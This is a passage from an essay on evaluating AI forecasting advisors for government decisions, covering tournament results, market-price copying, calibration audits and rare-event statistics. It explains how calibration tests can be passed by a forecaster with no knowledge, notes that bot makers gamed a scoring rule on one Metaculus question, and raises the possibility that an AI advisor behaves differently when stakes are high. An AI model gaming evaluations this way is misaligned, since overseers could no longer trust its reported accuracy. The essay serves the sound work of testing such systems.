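| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | yes | 42% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | yes | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no | 49.4% |
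| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no | 49.9% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) is the source of the summer figure and reports a p-value of 0.935. The professionals still do well as individuals. Four of the ten ranked above every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that its professionals led by a large margin. That was true of the results up to mid-2025, but the spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), did not appear until 2 September.

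Even with 99 questions, the spring score has a wide 95% confidence interval, from −4.87 to 2.37. That width implies that scores on single questions typically varied by about 18 points, so distinguishing a 1.25-point lead from chance would take roughly 800 questions. The results do rule out a large human lead, because even at the bottom of the interval the bots would give about 48% where the professionals gave 50%.

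Bots can also gain points without being more accurate. One question asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, and the scoring formula treated the answer as a continuous quantity. Some bot makers raised their scores by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which humans could not easily do because they had to draw their forecasts on a screen. When Metaculus finds such questions, it now converts them to a format that removes the advantage.

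Humans and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. Two humans finished ahead of the best bot in spring 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July, reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the cup for the first time.

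Luck plays a large part in a contest of that length. When Astral Codex Ten looked at the summer standings, only two of the humans from the spring top ten were there again, and a bot from the company Preseen had dropped to 40th. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, calls such contests "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He also notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information, so the bots are no longer competing against unaided people.

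In a survey quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster pointed out that with hundreds of entries, some bot will eventually look superhuman by luck. But luck is less likely to put the same entrants near the top of several tests. Cassi's system led the AI entries on ForecastBench, came sixth among the 173 bots in the spring tournament, and was fourth in the summer cup when de Neufville recorded the standings on 20 August.

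### Do the systems only copy market prices?

ForecastBench gives competitors the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, so a system can do fairly well on market questions by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, where 1 would be a perfect match. Cassi's system uses the price openly. If its own forecast is far from the market's, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. According to Bastani and colleagues, this step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters had the prices too, and one wrote that a market price of 36% looked about right.

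A good independent forecaster would also end up near a good market price, so a close match does not prove copying. A more informative test is whether a system improves on the price. Dominus ran this test on 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench, including the human one, and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests.

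Before that correction, two entries beat the market: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Luck alone would produce about two such results among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market. Dominus argues that these two still deserve attention because other people had named them before the analysis began. That is a fair defence of the superforecasters' result, but a weaker one for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out for its high score, probably on many of the questions the analysis used.

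The institute also runs its own simpler models with and without the market price. On the 0–100 scale, they score 51.5 without it, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would score about 70.9. These models lack the tools of the full systems, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much a good bot depends on the market. But *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about leading language models over 25 rounds, and finds that larger models add no more information than smaller ones.

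Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test of forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system matched the market but, according to its own output, had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s. The gain was small, since raising a forecast from 92% to 100% for an event that happens improves the Brier score by 0.0064.

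The difference is larger for elections. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the two on 16 races, using forecasts from the day before the vote. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where counting was unfinished, but the superforecasters were ahead whatever the result there. They had been more confident than the market in the Democratic candidates in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and all four won. But a national swing helps a party's candidates everywhere, so 16 races on one night are much weaker evidence than 16 unrelated questions.

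However, Astral Codex Ten reports that Preseen's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, which it could not have done by agreeing with the market's prices. Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat this because the AI had already taken most of the easy money. The result suggests that AI can find mistakes in markets that few skilled traders are watching. It is weaker evidence that AI can do so on a heavily traded question, such as whether a major war will begin.

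An AI advisor that is only as accurate as a good prediction market adds little for a prime minister on questions the market already covers. It could be very useful on other questions, but only if it can forecast well without a market price to draw on.

### Ranking new ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested AI systems in a business experiment without any market price. It used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training cutoffs. The researchers summarized each project in about 500 words, leaving out the product name, the money raised so far and backers' comments.

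Each model compared all 30 projects in pairs, in both orders, and picked the one it predicted would raise more money. The researchers turned each model's 870 comparisons into a ranking. They also had 346 managers each make a few of the same comparisons, and combined the answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper and on camera, so that they could not use AI. Everyone finished between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the fundraising was still open, and the researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive before the results were known.

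The table shows how closely some of these rankings matched the amounts the projects finally raised. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the result | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

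Most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result does not depend on one lucky model. The best model's lead over the managers is clear (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063) because 30 projects are a small sample. The Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI models tested, although they were among the strongest on most general tests. A government choosing an AI advisor could not safely assume that a model with strong general ability also forecasts well.

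Csaszar and colleagues show that several models could find signs of success in a plain description of a project, with no market to copy and no way to look up the answer. But the task was to rank the projects, so it measured discrimination, not calibration. It also didn't test forecasts about opponents, who might change their plans in response.

### Questions like a leader's

In a survey that Good Judgment describes, superforecasters thought that AI does best where data are plentiful, as in weather, sport and finance, and worse in geopolitics, where data are sparse and depend on context. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that dataset questions may favour AI, since they reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar things have happened. Good Judgment adds that the same is true of some market questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano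 Ronaldo at the World Cup.

de Neufville used to think that AI lacked the judgment for social and political questions, and has changed his mind. Human forecasters, he argues, often use judgment because the full analysis would take them too long, and an AI system can simply do the analysis. For one question in the Metaculus Cup, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the electoral board's documents. If he is right, looking things up is a large part of forecasting skill, and an AI advisor with access to a government's files could be very good at it. Nobody can look up what a foreign leader has not yet decided, though.

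Some of the questions in these tests resemble those that leaders face. The Metaculus Cup has included questions on who would win the elections in Nepal and whether the United States would attack Iran, but it has only about fifty questions a season on all subjects. ForecastBench uses ACLED's conflict data as one of five sources for its dataset questions. It generates those questions by applying templates to a statistical series, so they differ somewhat from the question of whether a particular army will cross a particular border.

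The Metaculus tournaments against professionals cover 17 categories, from geopolitics to cryptocurrencies. Four of them (politics, geopolitics, elections and nuclear risks) are close to a head of government's work. If the 99 spring questions were spread evenly, about 23 would fall in those four. The margin of error for those 23 would be about 8 points either way, compared with 3.6 for all 99, assuming that scores vary as much among the 23 as among the full set. A moderate lead by either humans or AI on wars and elections could therefore go unnoticed within an overall tie.

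Many of the questions are also easier than those leaders face in a crisis. In half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already thought the answer was nearly certain. The spring questions on Metaculus all had answers by May, at most a few months after the bots forecast them. Whether skill on such questions carries over to rare events is a separate problem.

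Alexander concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. His list of remaining challenges begins with conditional forecasts, such as the two behind the advice to mobilise.

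## What does a calibration audit prove?

When an AI advisor puts the chance of an invasion at 10%, the prime minister needs to know how often the events it rates at 10% happen. She cannot learn this from a tournament's Brier scores, because they combine calibration (the match between stated probabilities and frequencies) with discrimination (the ability to separate events that happen from those that don't). A calibration audit measures calibration separately. Researchers have audited weather forecasters, bridge players and intelligence analysts, and now audit language models too.

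### How an audit works

The auditor collects all the forecasts the advisor made in a certain period and finds out what happened in each case. The auditor then groups the forecasts by stated probability, so that all the 10% forecasts go together, and compares each group's probability with the share of its events that happened. Some gaps are due to chance, so the auditor puts a 95% interval around each observed share, which is roughly the range of true rates that could easily have produced the observed number of events. A stated probability outside that range is probably wrong.

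The table shows an audit of an imaginary advisor that made 200 forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Frequency | 95% interval | Forecasts × (frequency − 40%)² | Forecasts × (stated − frequency)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 16 | 20% | 13–30% | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 26–55% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 80 | 48 | 60% | 49–70% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 40% | | 6.4 | 4.0 |

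This advisor is overconfident. Events it rated at 10% happened 20% of the time, and events it rated at 80% happened 60% of the time. In both groups, the stated probability falls outside the interval for the observed rate. Events it rated at 40% happened 40% of the time, but with so few forecasts the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 55%.

The last two columns show how much each fault costs. An auditor can use them to split the Brier score into its three parts, by a method that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

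Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, so it depends only on the questions. It equals o(1 − o), where o is the share of all the events that happened, so here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Dividing the column totals by the number of forecasts gives a resolution of 6.4 ÷ 200 = 0.032 and a miscalibration of 4.0 ÷ 200 = 0.020. The advisor's score is therefore 0.24 − 0.032 + 0.020 = 0.228.

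Someone who said 40% every time would have scored 0.24. Compared with that baseline, the advisor's ability to tell events apart improved its score by 0.032, but its overconfidence cancelled more than half of that improvement. AI researchers often report a simpler figure, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the size of each group. In this example it is 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

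### Intelligence analysts and NATO officials

Few governments have audited their own advisers. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), one of the largest audits of real intelligence work, examined almost seven years of reports by 15 Canadian analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. In the internal versions, the analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

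Much of the work was deciding which judgments to count. The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were plain forecasts, and 1,943 of those gave a numerical probability. Two outside experts looked up the outcomes, but about a fifth of the forecasts were too vague to settle. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 remained. Mandel and Barnes worried that they had dropped the worst forecasts, so they repeated the calculation with the vague outcomes included, and again with unnumbered words like "could" counted as 50%. The Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090 and 0.097, which is still very good. They left out the conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of all judgments and are the kind the prime minister received.

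In Murphy's terms, the analysts' score was 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder and more important questions. Readers would have done better to take 75% on the unit's scale as 90%, and 90% as certain. This correction cut the typical gap between probability and frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But Mandel and Barnes tested the correction on the same forecasts they used to choose it, and they warn other agencies not to adopt it without studying their own records. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

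Military officers and officials have the opposite fault, overconfidence, at least when they answer quickly. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 of them, from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were taking courses at four defence colleges and schools. Each participant read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

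Their average Brier score was 0.280, so most of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They did have some knowledge, because the statements they rated more likely to be true were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. Friedman estimates that 96% of the participants would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer. A randomly chosen group first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. This group scored 0.274, which was better than the 0.291 for the rest but still worse than answering 50% to everything.

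Friedman also found a bias towards saying yes. For example, half of the participants might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. Anyone who asks one adviser "Will they invade?" could ask a second "Will they hold back?" and check whether the answers are consistent.

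The Canadians' working conditions may explain why they were so much better calibrated. They wrote about their own regions, chose what to forecast, and had time to think, and a manager reviewed each forecast. Friedman's participants answered other people's questions in a short survey. Most of the questions were about current facts, and the smaller set of forecasts showed even more overconfidence. Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition only. So how a government obtains its forecasts may matter as much as who makes them, and it can't learn much about considered forecasts from an audit of quick answers.

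### Language models

The same calculation is available for language models. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on questions from Polymarket, without a search tool or any background material. The table compares the Canadian analysts' result with the paper's result for Anthropic's Claude Opus on events classed as later than its training cutoff.

| | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
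|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts | 0.240 | 0.182 | 0.016 | 0.074 |
| Claude Opus, no search | 0.215 | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.193 |

On calibration alone, the model looks slightly better than the analysts, but it achieved only 16% of the highest possible resolution, while the analysts achieved 76%. The table shows that a calibration audit can miss most of the difference between two forecasters. It does not show who is the better forecaster, because the questions were different and the analysts had far more information.

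Newer models that can read search results show a similar pattern. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gave four models the same search results on 144 prediction-market questions from September 2026. The average of the four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market price, but its resolution was only about half as high. Where the models trailed the market most, it was mainly because they lacked public information. For example, one album sold 61,000 in its first week. Every search result had projected 46,000 or fewer, while traders were 99% sure of more than 50,000.

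Averages can also hide one badly calibrated model. Events that Claude Sonnet 5 gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time. In one case, the model mistook undated web pages about a 2018 win for pages about the coming match. Tao and colleagues had picked questions that the market priced between 10% and 90%, so a 5% forecast usually meant that the model disagreed sharply with traders, and it was often wrong when it did.

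Whether models are too confident or too cautious depends on the task. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Lukas Nel in which leading models were consistently overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four AI agents were underconfident about the results they thought most likely, with calibration errors of 7 to 12 percentage points. Favourites at that tournament also did better than the betting odds implied, so some of the apparent underconfidence may be luck. Gemini had the best calibration of the four on its top picks but the worst Brier score.

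Models seem much worse at judging their own abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates added up to about 54 solutions, but it found 9. The estimates were still somewhat informative, since it solved 3 of the 8 problems to which it gave an 80–89% chance and only 2 of the 42 to which it gave a 50–59% chance. A leader who asks an AI advisor how likely it is to have analysed a crisis correctly is also asking it to judge its own abilities, so good calibration on elections and share prices may not carry over.

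A model's stated confidence may also fail to reflect how much its answer varies when the question is repeated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes tests of EF-8B, a small forecasting model. The researchers asked it each of 296 questions many times while raising the setting that controls how random its answers are. The share of repeats that gave the model's most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but its confidence stayed near 50% and its accuracy near 37%. Repeating a question takes little effort, so an auditor could check for this in any model.

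Greater general ability does not always help either. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested models on series that grow faster and faster and may suddenly change course, as epidemics and financial bubbles do. The more capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of possible outcomes. A government would therefore have to audit each new version of its advisor on the types of question it intends to ask.

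### Passing the test without knowing anything

A forecaster who knows nothing about a subject can pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts partly at random. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved this in 1998, so good calibration alone does not show that a forecaster knows anything about the subject.

A weaker test shows the basic trick. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider an auditor who checks only whether the average forecast of rain matches the overall frequency of rain. To pass, the forecaster keeps a running total of the errors, then forecasts 100% if past forecasts have been too low on average and 0% if they have been too high. The total then moves back towards zero or stays where it is, whether or not it rains.

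A proper calibration test looks at each stated probability separately, so this trick is not enough. Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, explains the proof with a forecaster who may say only 25% or 75%. On such a coarse scale, the forecaster passes if it rains on no more than half of the 25% days and on at least half of the 75% days. The forecaster keeps two tallies:

- D is half the number of 75% days, minus the number of those days on which it rained.
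- E is the number of 25% days on which it rained, minus half the number of 25% days.

A positive tally means the forecaster is currently failing on that number. If D is zero or less, the forecaster says 75%. Otherwise, if E is zero or less, the forecaster says 25%. If both are positive, the forecaster says 25% with probability D ÷ (D + E), and 75% the rest of the time.

Suppose D is 10 and E is 5. The forecaster then says 25% with probability 2/3 and 75% with probability 1/3. If it rains, a 25% forecast raises E by half a day, and a 75% forecast lowers D by half a day. The rise in E is twice as likely as the fall in D, but D is twice as large, so their effects on D² + E² cancel on average. If it stays dry, both effects reverse and still cancel. This leaves an increase in the sum of at most ¼ per day. After T days the sum is therefore at most about T/4 (counting only positive tallies), and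 neither tally is typically larger than half the square root of T. After 10,000 days that is 50 days, or 0.5% of the record, and the percentage keeps shrinking as the record grows.

The forecaster has to randomise, because otherwise an opponent who controlled the weather could send rain after every 25% forecast and sunshine after every 75% forecast. In the theorem, the opponent may know the forecaster's method but has to choose the weather before seeing the randomly chosen forecast. Foster and Vohra's result also holds for finer scales, such as steps of one percentage point.

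A better test does not help an auditor if it reaches a verdict in finite time and reliably passes true experts, meaning people who know the real probabilities. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni showed that a forecaster who doesn't know the probabilities can pass any such test almost as reliably. His proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who picks the outcomes. Suppose the test passes true experts 95% of the time. If the forecaster knew what probabilities the opponent was using, they could pass 95% of the time by announcing them. A minimax theorem from game theory then implies that, even without knowing them, the forecaster can randomise their forecasts in a way that passes about 95% of the time against every possible sequence of outcomes.

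Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to auditors with unlimited data. Their result covers every test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, provided the test is unlikely to fail a true expert, whatever the real probabilities are. It assumes that the forecaster knows how the test works. Both proofs show that a winning strategy exists, but not that anyone could compute it for a complicated test. For plain calibration, though, a forecaster can carry out the strategy with pencil, paper and a few dice.

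### Harder tests to fool

Every way around these results drops one of their assumptions. The simplest is to score discrimination as well as calibration. An auditor might require a Brier score below 0.20 on questions where about half of the answers are yes. Some true experts would fail this test, because even someone who knows that a coin is fair cannot expect to score better than 0.25 on its tosses. A government can accept that, since it has little use for an expert on events that nobody can predict.

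Such a test is very hard to pass by luck. If each of 300 questions were a coin toss to the forecaster, it would need at least 217 correct calls to score 0.20, even with the best choice of confidence. The chance of that is less than one in a trillion. A forecaster could still take its discrimination from others, for instance by copying market prices, so the auditor also needs questions that no market covers.

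Another approach is to limit the possible worlds. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) shows why a benchmark alone is not enough. Suppose a forecaster passes by giving the sequence of outcomes that occurs a higher probability than the benchmark does. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible sequences. An ignorant forecaster can pick one at random, declare it impossible, and spread the probability the benchmark gave it over the others. Each of the other 1,023 sequences then has a slightly higher probability than under the benchmark, so the forecaster passes 99.9% of the time.

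The trick can fail if everyone accepts a theory that rules out such strange forecasts, for example the theory that tomorrow's risk depends only on today's situation. Pomatto proves exactly which theories make a reliable test possible. No theory of international politics is both this definite and widely accepted. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, requires only that the auditor have some prior opinion about which worlds are likely. To pass, a forecaster must beat the auditor's own forecasts and also keep differing from them. A true expert fails only when the auditor would quickly have learned the right probabilities anyway and so hardly needs an expert.

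Comparing several forecasters may be more practical. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a cross-calibration test, which groups occasions by what all the forecasters said. For example, it would group together every month in which one forecaster put the chance of rising unemployment at 40% and another put it at 30%. Unemployment cannot have risen in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if the forecasters disagree in this way often enough, at least one of them fails. A true expert always passes in the long run. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside a true expert fails in all but a small set of possible worlds ("small" in a technical sense from topology).

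Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a related test in 2008, which compares the probabilities two forecasters gave to what happened. If unemployment rose in 40 of 100 such months, the record would be about 10 times more probable under the first forecaster's numbers than under the second's. After 200 months with the same frequency, it would be about 90 times more probable. An ignorant forecaster cannot prepare for this test, because nobody can be sure of matching an expert's forecasts without knowing them.

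Both guarantees assume that one of the forecasters is an expert. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter test for groups that may contain no expert. Two ignorant forecasters will almost never both pass it, but it also fails some true experts. Since nobody knows the true probability of a war, a government that compared its AI advisor with a team of superforecasters would mostly learn which was better. It would learn nothing from questions on which they agreed.

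Auditors could also ask for more than one forecast at a time. Reliable tests exist if the forecaster provides a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every event after every possible course of history. No human adviser could write all of that down, but an AI adviser could at least answer thousands of questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" However, the known tests of this kind may never produce a verdict, so for now they are only of theoretical interest.

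### When other people choose the questions

The forecaster in Foster and Vohra's theorem can correct its tallies because it learns each outcome before making the next forecast. In a typical forecasting tournament, an AI system answers hundreds of questions before it learns most of the outcomes, so a forecaster that knew nothing could not correct its tallies in time. If it said 50% throughout and only 10% of the events happened, it would fail the audit.

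The best AI systems have also shown discrimination. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that they matched superforecasters, which they could not have done by balancing tallies. The theorem therefore gives little reason to suspect that these systems know nothing, though it is still a good reason not to accept calibration as evidence of knowledge when a developer offers nothing else.

Recalibration is a more ordinary counterpart to the theorem. Mandel and Barnes removed most of the Canadian analysts' miscalibration with a formula that contained no information about the Middle East. A developer can and should do the same to an AI advisor's output, because it makes the numbers easier to use. But the improved calibration is not evidence that the advisor understands the subject any better.

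The choice of questions matters even when nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose an advisor rates the risk of invasion at 10% in 20 border crises, and 6 of them end in invasion. The true rate is closer to 30%, and an audit of those crises alone would expose the error. But suppose the audit also covers 50 other forecasts of 10%, about by-elections and trade talks, and only one of these comes true. The total is then 7 events in 70 forecasts, and the advisor appears perfectly calibrated. An advisor that picked its own questions could add easy ones until its record looked like this. If other people set the questions, the advisor can't do this, but the same mixture can still arise by accident.

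An auditor can find the problem by checking wars, elections and trade separately. The auditor would be wise to choose these categories only after the advisor has submitted its forecasts, because Olszewski and Sandroni show that an ignorant forecaster can pass a long list of separate calibration checks if it knows the list in advance. They also show that no strategy is guaranteed to pass every possible test.

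## Can a record on common events say anything about rare ones?

An auditor can check an advisor's forecasts about wars separately from its forecasts about elections, but there are far fewer wars to check. Suppose the advisor also tells the prime minister that the border crisis has a 2% chance of growing into a war that draws in several other countries. Almost everything she knows about the advisor's accuracy comes from more ordinary events, such as elections, interest rates and small military moves.

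### Counting events that did not happen

Say the advisor has given a 1% chance to each of n events, and none of them has happened. Their true rate, p, could still be well above 1%. If the events are independent, the chance of seeing none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The bound is about 10% after 30 quiet outcomes and 2% after 150. A government that faced two such crises a year would need 75 years to collect 150 outcomes, and would then know only that the rate is probably below 2%. The same calculation can be applied to years instead of crises. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and 81 years without such use give an upper bound of 3.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of nuclear use over 25 years would be about 61%, so the record alone cannot show that the risk is low.

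Brier scores are even slower to reveal a mistake. Suppose the advisor says 2% for events that really happen 6% of the time. The expected penalty is (0.06 − 0.02)² = 0.0016 per question. On a single question, saying 2% scores 0.0032 better than saying 6% if nothing happens, and 0.0768 worse if the event occurs. These differences have a standard deviation of about 0.019, so the average penalty reaches two standard errors only after

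(2 × 0.019 ÷ 0.0016)² ≈ 560 independent questions

Counting events takes fewer questions. After about 140, the auditor would expect to see 8 events where the advisor's forecasts implied 3, a gap of two standard errors. But 140 is still a lot of questions about wars, and the difference between a 2% and a 6% risk matters to the decision. If a precaution would remove the risk entirely and costs 4% as much as the war would, it is worth taking at 6% but not at 2%.

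A forecaster can also score well without ever giving a warning. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, predicted whether conflict would escalate in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. It predicted no escalation every time, so it was right in 96% of cases but missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model caught all five, even without the countries' names. Its 17 false alarms reduced its accuracy to 86%, but a government worried about war would have learned more from its forecasts.

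All of these sums assume that the questions are independent, and crises rarely are. A deal between two great powers can calm several borders at once, and a war between them can unsettle several at once. A standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each related group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in a group. If 150 questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, they count as about 54 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 2% to roughly 5.6%. The auditor would have to guess the correlation, because a period in which nothing happens gives no information about which events tend to happen together. In the extreme case, asking about the same border every week for three years produces about 150 questions that together count as little more than one observation.

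### From weeks to decades

The tournaments in which AI systems now match the best human forecasters mostly cover the near future. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, scored models on 464 questions whose answers became known 38 days later on average. Old long-range predictions are hard to use instead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that many were too vague to score or depended on data that may no longer be reliable.

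The best evidence on long horizons comes from human forecasters. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions for the next 5, 10 and 25 years made by specialists and well-educated generalists, 13 of them in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Forecasters in both years estimated the chance that each of 21 candidate countries would declare itself a nuclear power, and those in 1997 also answered 40 questions about borders and secession. They spent about a minute on each country.

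Over 25 years, expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.034, against 0.057 for the others. On borders it was 0.097 against 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. Accuracy also declined 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons, where the specialists had done better from the start. This is some reason to look at an advisor's record on the subject in question before its overall score. But the samples were small, and Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

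Their results on nuclear war show how much a record can depend on luck. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and the generalists put it at 13%. Nobody used one in the next 25 years, so the specialists have the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73, and the generalists would look better. Nobody can tell which group was closer to the true risk. Even if that risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance that nobody used a nuclear weapon in 25 years.

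For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. This gives forecasters a good reason not to dismiss such risks, but it does little about the shortage of data. Telling a 2% probability from a 6% one would still take about 410 questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tests more directly whether near-term accuracy helps a leader choose between views of a distant risk. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. When the institute scored the first 38 of the 172 questions, it found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100. The accurate forecasters included both optimists and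 pessimists, so a leader could not use their records to choose between the two views. Skill on near-term questions may still carry over to distant ones, because 38 questions are not many and nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, four months of argument hardly changed either group's views.

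The same tournament gives reason for caution about forecasts of unprecedented events. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. One miss proves little, but across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%. Individual forecasters also did no better than a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur.

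Meliorists, one of two schools of thought that Tetlock and colleagues describe, expect forecasting skill to carry over to at least some distant or unusual questions. They argue that anyone who gives a good record no weight must be certain that the past is no guide to the future. Good Judgment offers an example from 2023. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, futures traders shifted towards betting that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right.

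The sceptics think that small accidents can change the course of world politics, and that apparent skill at long-range forecasting is usually luck. Logic also supports them, because two advisors could give identical forecasts on every common event while one gives major wars a 2% chance and the other gives them 6%. Their records on common events would be the same, so a leader could not use those records to decide which advisor to believe about a war.

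Which school is right about a particular advisor depends largely on how that advisor produces its forecasts. A superforecaster who starts from how often similar things have happened, and then adjusts for the news, can use the same method on a rare war. If the method works on a wide range of questions, that is a reason to give the 2% some weight. It is hard to confirm that an AI advisor uses the same method for common and rare events, and it might behave differently when the stakes are high. A survey of the field by Xu, Tang and colleagues, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), lists calibration under changed conditions among the things that future work still has to achieve.

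### Which past questions count?

Before the prime minister can use any record, she has to decide which past events resemble the current one. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. It affects both the advisor's estimate of the risk and her estimate of the advisor's accuracy.

The choice can change the answer a great deal. In 5 of the 42 cases in the nuclear forecasts, the country became a declared nuclear power within 25 years, a rate of 12%. The researchers had listed only plausible candidates. If they had included all of the world's roughly 200 countries in both years, the same 5 cases would have given a rate of just over 1%. The dates a study covers matter too. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's annual risk of dying in a terrorist attack at 1 in 3.5 million between 1970 and 2007. Most of those deaths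 happened on one day in September 2001, so a study that stopped in 2000 would have given a far lower figure.

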